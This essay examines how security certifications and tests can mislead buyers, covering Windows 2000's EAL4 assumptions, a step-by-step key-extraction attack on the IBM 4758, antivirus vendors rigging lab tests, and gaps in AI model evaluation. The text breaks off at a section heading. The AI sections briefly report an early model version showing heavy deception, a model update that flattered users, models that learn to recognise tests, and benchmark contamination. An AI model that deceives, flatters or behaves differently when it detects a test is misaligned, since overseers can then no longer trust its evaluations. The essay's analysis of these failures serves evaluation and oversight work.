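In October 2002 Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4. Its Security Target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile for operating systems, with some additions. The profile was meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidents and casual attempts to break in. According to the profile, it wasn't intended for systems facing determined, well-funded attackers.

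Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who was building a rival operating system, told readers of *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* not to connect such a computer to the Internet, use email on it or install software unless they trusted the developer completely. He also explained why a buyer learns nothing from the level alone. Suppose a customer needs a program that always paints the screen black, and a vendor gets EAL4 for a program that very reliably paints it red. The evaluators may have done excellent work, but the program is useless to that customer.

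The evaluation also assumed that any system communicating with the certified one was under the same management and the same security policy, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*. An office PC that fetched a web page from another company's server did not meet this condition. The Register's reporter also found an assumption that administrators were not malicious, and one that ruled out starting the computer from a floppy disk.

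Mike Nash, Microsoft's vice president in charge of security, defended the evaluation by telling the company's press office that it covered more real-world scenarios than any other operating system's evaluation. He said that Sun's Solaris had been certified against the same profile, but without features such as file encryption and private network links. This doesn't contradict Shapiro's criticism, because although Microsoft had included more functions, the evaluators still assumed that nobody would attack them with much determination.

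Shapiro conceded that no operating system profile was more complete, and that commercial Unix systems and Linux did no better against it. When a correspondent pointed out that the profile described its environment as "moderate" risk, Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word unfortunate and attributed it to a kind of grade inflation among people who feared that strict requirements would look impossible to meet.

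Both the profile and Microsoft's own guide were public, so a careful buyer could have found these limits. But a buyer who knew only that Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 could not have told that the certificate assumed friendly users.

Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Ware Report proposed certifying each installation as well as each design. Inspectors would visit the site and check the equipment, the communication links and the way staff ran them, which would test assumptions about the product's surroundings. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 kept only design certification, so the buyer has to find out whether the evaluators' assumptions hold.

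### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was a circuit card that banks used to guard their encryption keys, including the keys for calculating customers' PINs. In November 1998 it became the first product to earn an overall rating of level 4, the highest under FIPS 140. Layers of tamper-detecting mesh and hard resin, along with temperature and X-ray sensors, protected it against anyone trying to open it. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, extracted keys from it without breaching any of these defences.

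They attacked the card's software, which IBM's *Security Policy* (1998) divides into four layers. The level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the two lowest layers, which start the card and control what can be loaded onto it. Customers added the operating system and the application afterwards. For banks, the application was usually IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which controlled who could do what with the keys. Dartmouth's *FIPS 140-1 Validation Certificates*, a list kept by a leader of the card's software team, shows a separate level 3 certificate for the operating system in 2000 and none for the application layer.

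The CCA was supposed to stop any single employee from learning an important key. It would release a key only in encrypted form, under another key that was at least as strong. The weakness came from the way it handled triple DES, the usual encryption method in banking at the time. Triple DES uses a 112-bit key made of two 56-bit halves, K₁ and K₂, and applies the older DES method three times:

C = E_K₁(D_K₂(E_K₁(P)))

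Here P is the original data, C is the result, E means encrypt and D means decrypt. If the halves of the key are identical, the decryption in the middle cancels the first encryption, and only a single DES encryption remains. The designers of triple DES wanted this because it lets new equipment work with old. But a 112-bit key like this has only 56 unknown bits.

Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, showed how a dishonest employee could use this. In its simplest form, the attack has five steps:

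1. The employee has the card create two keys with identical halves, which we can call AA and BB. The employee doesn't know A or B.
2. The card encrypts a known value under each key. On a separate computer, the employee encrypts the same value under every possible 56-bit key until the results match, first for A and then for B.
3. The employee swaps the halves to make a new key, AB. The CCA checked that each piece was a left or a right half, but not that the two pieces came from the same key.
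4. Because its halves differ, AB counts as a full-strength 112-bit key, and the card agrees to export the bank's PIN key encrypted under it.
5. The employee, who knows both A and B, decrypts the PIN key.

The search is shorter because the attacker can check each half of the key separately, which takes at most 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ guesses. With a genuine 112-bit key, the attacker can't tell whether one half is right until the other half is right too, and so has to try every pair, up to 2⁵⁶ × 2⁵⁶ = 2¹¹² combinations.

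Even 2⁵⁷ trials was a lot for an amateur in 2001, but the CCA did not limit how many keys a user could create. An attacker who creates 2¹⁶ keys of the same kind needs to find only one, and can compare each trial with all the results at once. Each search then takes about 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁶ = 2⁴⁰ trials.

| What the attacker searches for | Approximate number of trials |
|---|---|
| Both halves of a 112-bit key together | 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³ |
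| Two 56-bit halves, one after the other | 2 × 2⁵⁶, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Two halves, with 2¹⁶ possible targets for each | 2 × 2⁴⁰, or 2.2 × 10¹² |

*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, by Clayton and Bond, describes the changes needed to carry out the attack. Step 2 didn't work as it stood because the card would not encrypt a value of the user's choice under a key meant for exporting other keys. Clayton and Bond therefore searched for an ordinary data key first, then used it as the known value in a search for an export key. They also created the keys in families whose members differed in known ways, so finding one revealed the rest. As a result, one search for an export key supplied both halves, and they could collect everything they needed from the card before searching.

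The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes an attack that used a $995 circuit board to test 33 million keys a second. The board would have taken an average of 34.6 years to find one particular DES key, but with 16,384 targets it had an even chance of finding one within 25.4 hours. The researchers ran the attack twice, and the four searches took between 5 and 22 hours each. According to the paper, an insider would also have needed about 20 minutes alone with the card and one person's permission to combine parts of keys.

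IBM warned its customers in November 2001 and released corrected software in February 2002. While studying the attack, IBM's engineers found that joining the halves hadn't been necessary. The CCA's specification prohibited exporting a full-strength key under a key with identical halves, but the program allowed it.

An evaluation of the CCA might have caught that programming error, because a tester could have tried the prohibited export and seen it succeed. The swapped halves were harder to catch because the specification permitted them, so a laboratory that only compared the program with its specification would have passed it. Evaluating the banking software would have given someone a reason to look for such flaws, though they might not have found them.

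IBM's choice of boundary was defensible. IBM sold the card as a base on which customers could build anything from postage meters to banking systems, and it expected them to have their own software evaluated on top of the certified hardware. Its security policy stated the boundary clearly, but its sales material was less careful. An IBM brochure offered the CCA as something to load "into the FIPS 140-1 certified Coprocessor". Anderson and Fuloria write that most customers didn't know that the certificate left out the banking software, and that IBM did little to tell them.

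Evaluating each component separately doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a flaw may appear only when the components work together. Certification agencies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain developed a method in which evaluators of software on a certified component would receive only a shortened report on that component. Karger and Kurth, of IBM and the evaluation company atsec, accept this for low levels of assurance but argue that at high levels it can leave serious vulnerabilities undetected.

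### Exact conformance and its limits

*On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blogger's reply to Shapiro, notes that when Windows 2000 was certified, Protection Profiles were optional, took a lot of work to write and hadn't caught on as their designers had probably expected. A vendor could instead write its own requirements and have the laboratory check its product against them.

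The US scheme responded by requiring exact conformance. A firewall vendor can no longer drop a requirement that its product fails, or assume friendlier users than its competitors do. It can choose only among the options in the profile, such as which of several encryption methods to support, and the laboratory runs tests published for the whole category. Buyers can therefore compare two certified firewalls, which they couldn't do when each vendor had written its own requirements. The 2022 revision of Common Criteria added exact conformance to the standard. The drawback, according to Patel, is that buyers lose the graded depth of evaluation that the old levels provided.

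The method moves the decision about scope from each vendor to whoever writes the profile, but vendors can influence the profile too. Anderson and Fuloria describe European profiles for devices that create legally binding electronic signatures. After vendors lobbied heavily, the profiles were aimed at smartcards. A smartcard has no trustworthy screen of its own, so even if a card met every requirement in the profile, malicious software on the owner's PC could display one document and have the card sign another. Similarly, American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock must resist picking but did not mention bumping, in which a burglar inserts a cut-down key and taps it until the pins jump. Anderson and Fuloria say vendors had in effect written these standards around threats they could handle.

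Some products don't fit the profile for their category. Patel gives the example of a profile that required a device to store its security log locally, when one product on sale had no local storage for the log. The US scheme had to issue a ruling to settle the matter. Even a well-made program may fail a profile written for self-contained devices if it runs on someone else's computer. The vendor can then renegotiate its claims, give up, or change the product, which is usually the slowest option. Patel thinks most such cases arise because vendors commit to a profile to reach a market before checking their product against each requirement.

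Exact conformance also barely specifies how hard the evaluator should attack. In these evaluations the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tests whether they apply, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The prescribed tests check requirements one at a time, and Patel notes that no test covers how they interact. The 4758 attack depended on such an interaction, because it combined two operations that were each legitimate: creating keys with identical halves and exporting a key under a strong one.

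### What AI developers choose to test

A Protection Profile for AI models would be hard to write. A requirement for a router can be a list of encryption methods, which the evaluator tries one by one. Patel points out that a machine-learning component has no comparable list, because its behaviour comes from training and people discover its typical failures through use and attack. Patel considers it an open question what a requirement should state, even for a simple classifier. Without a Protection Profile, each developer decides the scope of its own system card.

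Developers decide which dangers to measure, and they can change the list from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) rated the product for persuasion, among other risks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, saying it would deal with that risk through usage rules and other policies. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published that month, assessed the new models in the three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced the change and gave reasons, but someone comparing the ratings in the two cards could wrongly conclude that the persuasion risk had gone away.

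Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025) also disclosed gaps in the company's testing. Anthropic ran no dedicated chemical-weapons tests of its own because it prioritized biological weapons, and it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks. A developer with limited staff has to set priorities, and because the card disclosed them, readers at least know to look elsewhere for evidence about chemical weapons.

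Developers must also choose between testing the bare model and testing the product that people use. A product may add a web browser, the ability to run programs or access to the user's files, and these tools let the model do things it can't do in a plain conversation. A test of the bare model is a little like the 4758's hardware certificate, in that it can be accurate about the component without covering the combination that customers buy. In July 2025, OpenAI published a separate system card for ChatGPT agent, a product with a browser and a command line, and as a precaution treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Three months earlier, it had placed o3 below that threshold. ChatGPT agent used a different model from o3, so the tools may not explain the change, but the separate card gave readers an assessment of the product itself. No developer can do this for everything its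 customers build, just as IBM couldn't for the software that others would load onto its card.

The results also depend on whether the safeguards are on. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 out of 100 dangerous questions, but its safeguards block 95% of those answers. A tester who leaves the safeguards on gets 4 correct answers, and one who turns them off gets 80. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model can answer few of the questions, even though a user who got past the safeguards could get all 80 answers. The higher score alone doesn't show how well the safeguards work. Testing only with safeguards on, and without trying to break them, relies on the same assumption as the Windows 2000 certificate, that users will be friendly. Anthropic avoided this in its weapons tests of Claude Opus 4 by including versions of the model without its usual training to refuse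 harmful requests.

The widest gap appears when a vendor releases a model without a system card. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covered seven leading developers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were found to have reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The index relied largely on what companies had made public, so a developer that had tested thoroughly in private could look the same as one that had not tested.

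## When the tested version is not the version people use

Even a test with a sensible scope applies only to one version of a product with one set of settings. Customers may be running something else, because the vendor gave the tester a special version or has updated the product since the test. Supplying a special version can be cheating, while updates are usually good, but in both cases customers rely on a result for software they don't have.

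Testers sometimes need a special version of a product. Some requirements specify how a device must respond to an internal fault, for example by refusing to start after a failed self-test. Patel explains that an evaluator often can't cause the fault from outside, so the vendor supplies a build with a way to trigger it. The laboratory knows that this build differs slightly from the product customers will get, whereas in the best-known antivirus case the laboratories had to discover the difference themselves.

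### Qihoo 360

Qihoo 360, a Beijing company, gave away antivirus software and reported 509 million monthly users of its PC products at the end of 2014. The software came with four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. Qihoo had developed one of them, QVM, and licensed another from Bitdefender, a Romanian security company. The Tom's Guide article *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports that Qihoo, previously a middling performer, had just tied with Bitdefender and Kaspersky for first place in an AV-TEST comparison.

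On 20 April 2015 an anonymous writer on a Chinese publishing platform accused Qihoo of cheating in AV-Comparatives' tests. The article prompted AV-Comparatives to investigate, according to *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015). AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin joined the investigation, and the three laboratories published their findings on 30 April in a joint statement, which Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes at length.

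The laboratories found that every version Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine on by default and QVM off. As far as they could tell, these defaults were reversed in the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets. Users could change the settings, but laboratories test the defaults because most people never change them.

When the laboratories asked for an explanation, Qihoo first admitted to smaller changes. It had turned on detection of pirated software and licence-key generators, and it had directed the product's online lookups to servers nearer the laboratories. It took several more requests before Qihoo confirmed that the engines differed too. The finding therefore rests on the vendor's admission as well as the laboratories' comparison.

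Computerworld reports that the laboratories got the software from Qihoo because it wasn't widely available outside China. The laboratories also found the test configuration in seemingly public sections of Qihoo's websites, so downloading the software themselves might not have helped.

The laboratories revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo had accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of submitting special versions. The laboratories found markers bearing the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, and similar ones in Qihoo's. They found no evidence of a significant advantage and accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations, but stripped Tencent of its rankings a few days later.

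Qihoo replied in English that it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the products and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It reportedly left the outside engine off in the public version because most of its users had less powerful computers, but set that concern aside to suit laboratory conditions. On Facebook, Qihoo added that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign laboratories, which counted some add-ons popular in China as malware. It then withdrew from all three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

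Some evidence supports Qihoo's claim that it declared the configuration. In a forum thread, *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate* (2015), a user quoted a test report as stating that the product "uses the Bitdefender engine but no QVM engine". If the quotation is accurate, at least one laboratory knew which engine it was testing, but it may not have known that customers got the opposite arrangement. The point about weak computers doesn't help Qihoo much, because people whose machines couldn't comfortably run the Bitdefender engine had little use for that engine's scores.

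It is harder to tell how much protection the public version lacked. The laboratories called the difference considerable. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page shows a large gap for a later product, which in October 2017 scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines. But the page also lists a "QVM" version that scored 5.5 in December 2014. If QVM was off in everything Qihoo submitted, according to the joint statement, that label is wrong and the 5.5 is another engine's score.

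### When a patch leaves the certificate behind

Even when a vendor is honest, patching a certified product can create the same gap between the version tested and the version in use. Operators, like those of Citrix's NetScaler gateway, must then either leave the certified version or keep running software with a known flaw.

If attackers already know about the flaw, patching is nearly always safer. But an agency that must use certified products has a reason to wait, and no outsider has checked that the patch doesn't introduce a new fault. Patel describes some organisations that patched and are no longer compliant, and others that stayed compliant but are exposed. A certificate can also stop applying because someone changes the settings. An administrator may enable an outdated encryption method for one old machine, or forget to reverse a change made while troubleshooting, and nothing warns anyone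 that the product is no longer covered.

Common Criteria has a procedure for extending certificates to changed products. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the committee that maintains the standard, sets out three routes:

| Route | What has changed | Who does the testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The product, in ways that barely affect the earlier evidence | Usually the vendor | The existing certificate also covers the new version |
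| Re-evaluation | The product, in ways that undermine the earlier evidence | A laboratory | A new certificate |
| Re-assessment | Methods of attack, but not the product | The original laboratory | The certificate may last longer, stay as it is or lapse |

To use maintenance, the vendor writes a report on each change and its effects, and the national body decides whether the changes are minor. A bug fix may be minor or major, because changing a few lines of code can have far-reaching effects. Maintenance is generally available for up to two years after certification.

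In March 2025 the US scheme approved maintenance for CertAgent, a program that issues digital credentials. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025) describes several new features and fixes, including a fix for web pages that might have let an attacker insert malicious scripts. The vendor rated this change minor because it didn't affect any certified security requirement, so the rating doesn't mean the flaw was harmless.

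The vendor also did the testing. It sent the new version over a million requests to check one repair, and searched a public database for known flaws in the product's software components. The search returned 83 results for the web server component. Four applied to the version in use, and the vendor concluded that none of them affected CertAgent. These checks look careful, but a certification system designed around testing by outside laboratories relies here on the vendor's own evaluation, which a national body reviews on paper.

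The release notes for the new version are dated 3 January, and the scheme approved it 66 days later. Most of the delay wasn't the scheme's fault, since the vendor dated its report only three days before the approval. Still, if a vendor released a patch every 91 days and each took 66 days to be approved, an operator who installed every patch immediately would run an approved version for only 25 days of each cycle.

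Maintenance also does not cover new methods of attack. For those, the vendor can request a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory repeats its search for vulnerabilities. If the product does worse than before, the certificate stays valid only if the vendor publishes the report, which reveals the product's lower resistance to attack. Otherwise, the certificate moves to the archive.

### The FIPS 140 queue

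Moving off a validated version has more serious consequences under FIPS 140, because US agencies must treat unvalidated encryption as providing no protection. A patch to a validated module requires revalidation. The programme has a shorter route for changes that only fix published vulnerabilities, but government reviewers still have to process the submission.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) has had trouble keeping up with reviews. In February 2024 it decided to grant provisional validations to modules submitted before that year. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, reports that only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by then, about two years after reviews began.

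More recent waits have also been long. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security engine, the module joined the public list in May 2025, waited 329 days for its review to begin and reached the final stage in June 2026. Other sec-certs entries show that an Intel module waited 250 days for review to begin and a Linux component waited 207. Three modules are too few to establish an average wait.

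The queue seems to have shortened since. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules, nine of them without details. Only 13 of those with details were waiting for a review to start. Nine of the 13 had started waiting within the previous five weeks, and the other four had been waiting since 2025. Those four may reflect unpaid fees rather than a shortage of reviewers, because a laboratory must pay a fee before the review can begin. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026, as Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. NIST's list shows that by 18 November reviewers had already sent comments on it and were handling the response.

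Certificates can also become outdated without any change to the product. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate to move to the historical list in September 2026. NIST's *Validated Modules* says agencies shouldn't put historical modules in new systems but can still buy them for existing ones if they decide the risk is acceptable. Historical status doesn't mean that anyone has found a flaw, and it is milder than revocation, after which a vendor can no longer use the certificate to show compliance.

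### Patches under the European scheme

The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025, includes a way to approve some patches in advance. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, a vendor can ask the laboratory to evaluate its patching process along with the product. The vendor can then use that process for three kinds of patch, and must notify the certification body or the laboratory within five working days.

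If the patch affects only parts outside the Target of Evaluation, the certificate stays as it is. If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body can update the certificate. If it fixes a critical vulnerability, the laboratory must re-evaluate the product, but the vendor may release the patch in the meantime. Operators no longer have to wait for the re-evaluation before they install the fix, but until it is finished they run code that the laboratory hasn't fully checked.

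Vendors can choose whether to have their patching process certified, but a vendor that learns of a possible vulnerability in a certified product must analyse its impact, report to the certification body and propose a remedy if the product needs one. A vendor that doesn't can lose the certificate. These duties continue after the laboratory has finished its work, which suits software better than a single examination does.

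### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a special version also caused trouble on LMArena, a website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time.

When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model, it advertised a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. That rating put the model in second place. The announcement attributed it to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different model, without the experimental version's long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to voters. The site then added the public version, which ranked 32nd.

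Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was optimized for chat and also did well on LMArena. It said developers could now customize the public model. Like Qihoo, Meta had disclosed something, but its headline result came from a version customers didn't have. The public model was easy to obtain, so LMArena could measure the difference within days.

### AI models before and after release

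Outside testers often have to work on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training has finished. Their tests take days or weeks, and the developer may keep changing the model until shortly before release. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the final model had improvements that could matter to the result, including the ability to handle longer texts. Testing an early checkpoint can therefore underestimate what the released model can do.

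Testing a different version can also make the model look worse behaved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much of it in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic reported this in its system card and argued, from its own tests, that later training had largely fixed the problem. Readers had an outside assessment of the unreleased version, but only Anthropic's word that the released one was better.

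Models keep changing after release, sometimes under the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days withdrew the update because the model had started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI had not specifically tested for this before the update. Developers can also alter behaviour without retraining. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its Grok chatbot, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Developers can change safeguards just as quickly, for instance by loosening a filter that blocks too many harmless questions.

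Patel sees the same problem with any cloud service, because the vendor runs the only copy and may update it every day. By the time a months-long evaluation ends, the tested build is long out of date. Patel suggests that schemes might certify the process that produces the builds and check occasional samples, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change, but neither idea is ready for use.

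### Identifying the tested version

A version number doesn't reliably identify the software that was tested. Patel describes vendors whose documents name a version but can't connect it to the software file the laboratory received. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, provides that connection because changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If the laboratory publishes the hash of the file it tested, buyers can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

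This works well for downloaded software and for AI models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. It wouldn't necessarily have exposed Qihoo, which had put the test configuration on web pages that looked public. The same file can also behave differently in different places, for example if it queries an online service or detects that it is running in a laboratory.

When a model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders have no file to check. The developer could publish a hash of the weights and let an auditor confirm that the servers use those weights. It could also offer dated snapshots that it promises not to alter, so that others can repeat a test later. Either measure would need to cover the system prompt, the safeguards and any tools as well as the weights, since a change to any of them can alter the answers.

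Testers could also buy access through ordinary customer accounts without saying who they are. They would then see what customers see, at least on that day. But they couldn't switch off the safeguards, and the developer might suspend their accounts if they kept asking about nerve agents. Testers who also have early access could put the same questions to the version the developer supplied and the one customers get.

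A small sample can miss a small change. If two versions answer differently on 1% of questions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen questions all miss the difference is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 questions and 5% for 300. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers have to compare patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for companies that host Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Some of the hosts may have compressed the models to save money, without intending to deceive anyone.

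## When a product is tuned to a test it can predict

A vendor can submit exactly the software its customers use and still get a misleading score. If the vendor can guess what the test will contain, it can do test-specific tuning, which means changing the product in ways that raise its test score without a matching gain in ordinary use.

Many changes that vendors make because of tests are real improvements. For example, when a vendor rewrites its scanner after a bad speed score, its customers' computers get faster.

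Tuning is also easy to confuse with some problems that need different remedies. One is contamination, where an AI model's training data contains the test questions. This is often accidental, because developers collect training text from public websites where people post the questions. Another is software designed to detect a test and behave differently until it is over. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, fully controlled their emissions only under test conditions. An AI model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. New questions help against contamination, but a model may recognise them as a test just as easily as old ones.

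### Tencent and the renamed files

The joint investigation of Qihoo 360 in April 2015 found no significant advantage for Tencent, but it covered only protection tests. AV-TEST then examined its own speed tests and soon announced, as Graham Cluley reported, that a company other than Qihoo might be manipulating them.

An antivirus program slows a computer down partly by checking files as other programs open them. AV-TEST measured this slowdown by running a set of programs, including Acrobat Reader, with the antivirus product installed. In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, says the company became suspicious because Tencent's speed had improved so much from one month to the next.

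AV-TEST found that the scanner in Tencent's product skipped programs whose names were on a list. The list contained all the programs in the speed test, including some that were not widely used. Each month it grew to include the programs that AV-TEST was about to use in its next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's product became much slower.

Renaming a program doesn't change its contents or behavior, so a product whose scanner has really become more efficient should stay fast after the renaming. A product that remembers which files it has already checked should also stay fast, as long as it identifies them by a cryptographic hash of their contents. This shortcut is legitimate and helps every customer who opens the same program twice.

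| Why the product became faster | What happens when the tester renames the files |
|---|---|
| The scanner is more efficient | The product stays fast |
| It skips files whose contents it has already checked | The product stays fast |
| It skips files with certain names | The product slows down |

The experiment has one possible confounder. Malware often hides under a false name, so even a scanner that wasn't tuned to the test might take longer over a copy of Acrobat Reader with an unfamiliar name. A tester can allow for this by renaming the same files for several products and checking whether one slows down much more than the others. Marx didn't say whether AV-TEST had done this, or how much slower Tencent's product became. But the list itself is hard to explain innocently, because a vendor that wanted to save its customers time would exempt popular programs and have no reason to add obscure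 ones just as a laboratory started using them.

Tencent may have learned about the programs from the tests themselves. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, John Hawes of Virus Bulletin says it was very difficult to keep anything secret because Tencent's software sent so much data back to the company. He also warns that malware with one of the listed names could escape scanning, putting customers at risk.

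Unlike Qihoo, Tencent had not prepared a special version for the laboratories. The laboratories' joint statement, which Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* quotes in full, said the changes were in "all recent public versions", so AV-TEST would not have avoided them by downloading the product from Tencent's website. The statement also said the changes gave normal users little benefit and could weaken their protection.

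Tencent emphasized this difference in its reply. *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He, 2015) quotes Wu Bo, a manager of Tencent's PC security products, who said the laboratories had tested exactly what users got and that it was worth sacrificing "minimal security" for a large gain in speed. That argument might justify a list of common programs, but not one that followed AV-TEST's choices. Wu also said AV-Comparatives would not cancel any of Tencent's awards because the speed problem hadn't affected its tests, although The Register reported that all three laboratories had withdrawn awards. The joint statement promised to revoke only "affected" certifications, so AV-Comparatives may have had none to revoke.

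One reader of Cluley's article, who had developed antivirus software 25 years earlier, blamed AV-TEST for using fixed file names and estimated that the code to randomise them would take minutes to write. The criticism is fair, because random names would have made the trick useless. But it doesn't excuse Tencent, whose customers had a scanner that would let a file through because of its name.

### The WildList and fresh malware

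Testers can rename a file in seconds, but assembling a new collection of malware takes much more work. For years many testers relied on the WildList, which began in 1993 and recorded viruses that volunteers, mostly antivirus researchers, had found on users' computers. Virus Bulletin's VB100 certification required a product to detect every virus on the list.

The list worked well as a minimum standard because its viruses were known to be real and in circulation, which left little to argue about. Antivirus companies had usually had time to study them, so they had little excuse if their product missed one.

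The WildList test was much less useful for ranking products. Hawes (2015) reported in *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* that most products had no problem with the WildList. If 30 products all detect everything, the test can't show which is best. A vendor could also get a perfect score by adding a fingerprint of each listed file to its product. Suppose two products both detect all 1,000 viruses on a list, but one relies on fingerprints and the other also recognises suspicious behaviour. Against 100 new viruses, the first might detect 20 and the second 90, a difference the list wouldn't show.

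Laboratories therefore added tests with fresh malware, some of it from websites that were attacking visitors that day. In 2009 Virus Bulletin began comparing each product's detection rate on malware from the weeks before the vendor submitted the product with its rate on malware that first appeared in the week after. The product couldn't contain fingerprints of the later files, so its score on them depended on how well it recognised unfamiliar threats.

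Fresh samples have drawbacks too. The laboratory has to decide quickly whether a file that few people have studied is malicious, and mistakes can change the scores. Malicious websites often disappear within hours, so other testers may not be able to repeat the test.

NIST avoids these difficulties in its algorithm tests for FIPS 140 because each input has exactly one correct output, which NIST's server can calculate for new inputs. A vendor can't prepare a list of answers, since a common form of encryption with a 128-bit key and 128-bit blocks has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and block.

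Testing with new inputs can still miss rare errors. If an implementation gives the wrong answer for one input in four billion, 10,000 random inputs have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of revealing the error. A dishonest vendor could also make a module that encrypts correctly during the test and leaks its keys later.

Most tests of AI models are more like malware tests than encryption tests. No formula gives the right answer to a new question about repairing a program or diagnosing a patient, so experts have to write the questions and check the answers. Because that is expensive, testers reuse questions for years, and the questions are often public.

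### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. The model receives the code of an open-source project and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix. It succeeds if the fixed program passes tests that the model doesn't see while it works. But the projects, the original fixes and the tests are all on the public web, where AI developers collect training data.

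OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, after an audit described in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of these problems (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Faults are probably less common in the other 362 problems, because OpenAI picked the audited ones on the basis that they were hard for its model.

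In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific detail of the original fix, such as the name of a new function that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. A programmer could therefore fix the bug and still fail the tests.

These faults also favor a model that has seen the original fix, because it can supply the name the tests require, while a model that has only reasoned about the problem has to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added this option around version 4.1 or 4.2.

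OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the exact wording of some problems or the original fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given some away, although another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the exercise shows that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but not how many points they gained from it.

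OpenAI was judging a benchmark that it had helped create and on which its competitors also reported scores. But the problems were public, so others could check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did its own review and also labels the benchmark flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis soon replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ratings. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's 113 problems are new and that their creators never submitted the solutions to the open-source projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

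### Comparing public questions with unseen ones

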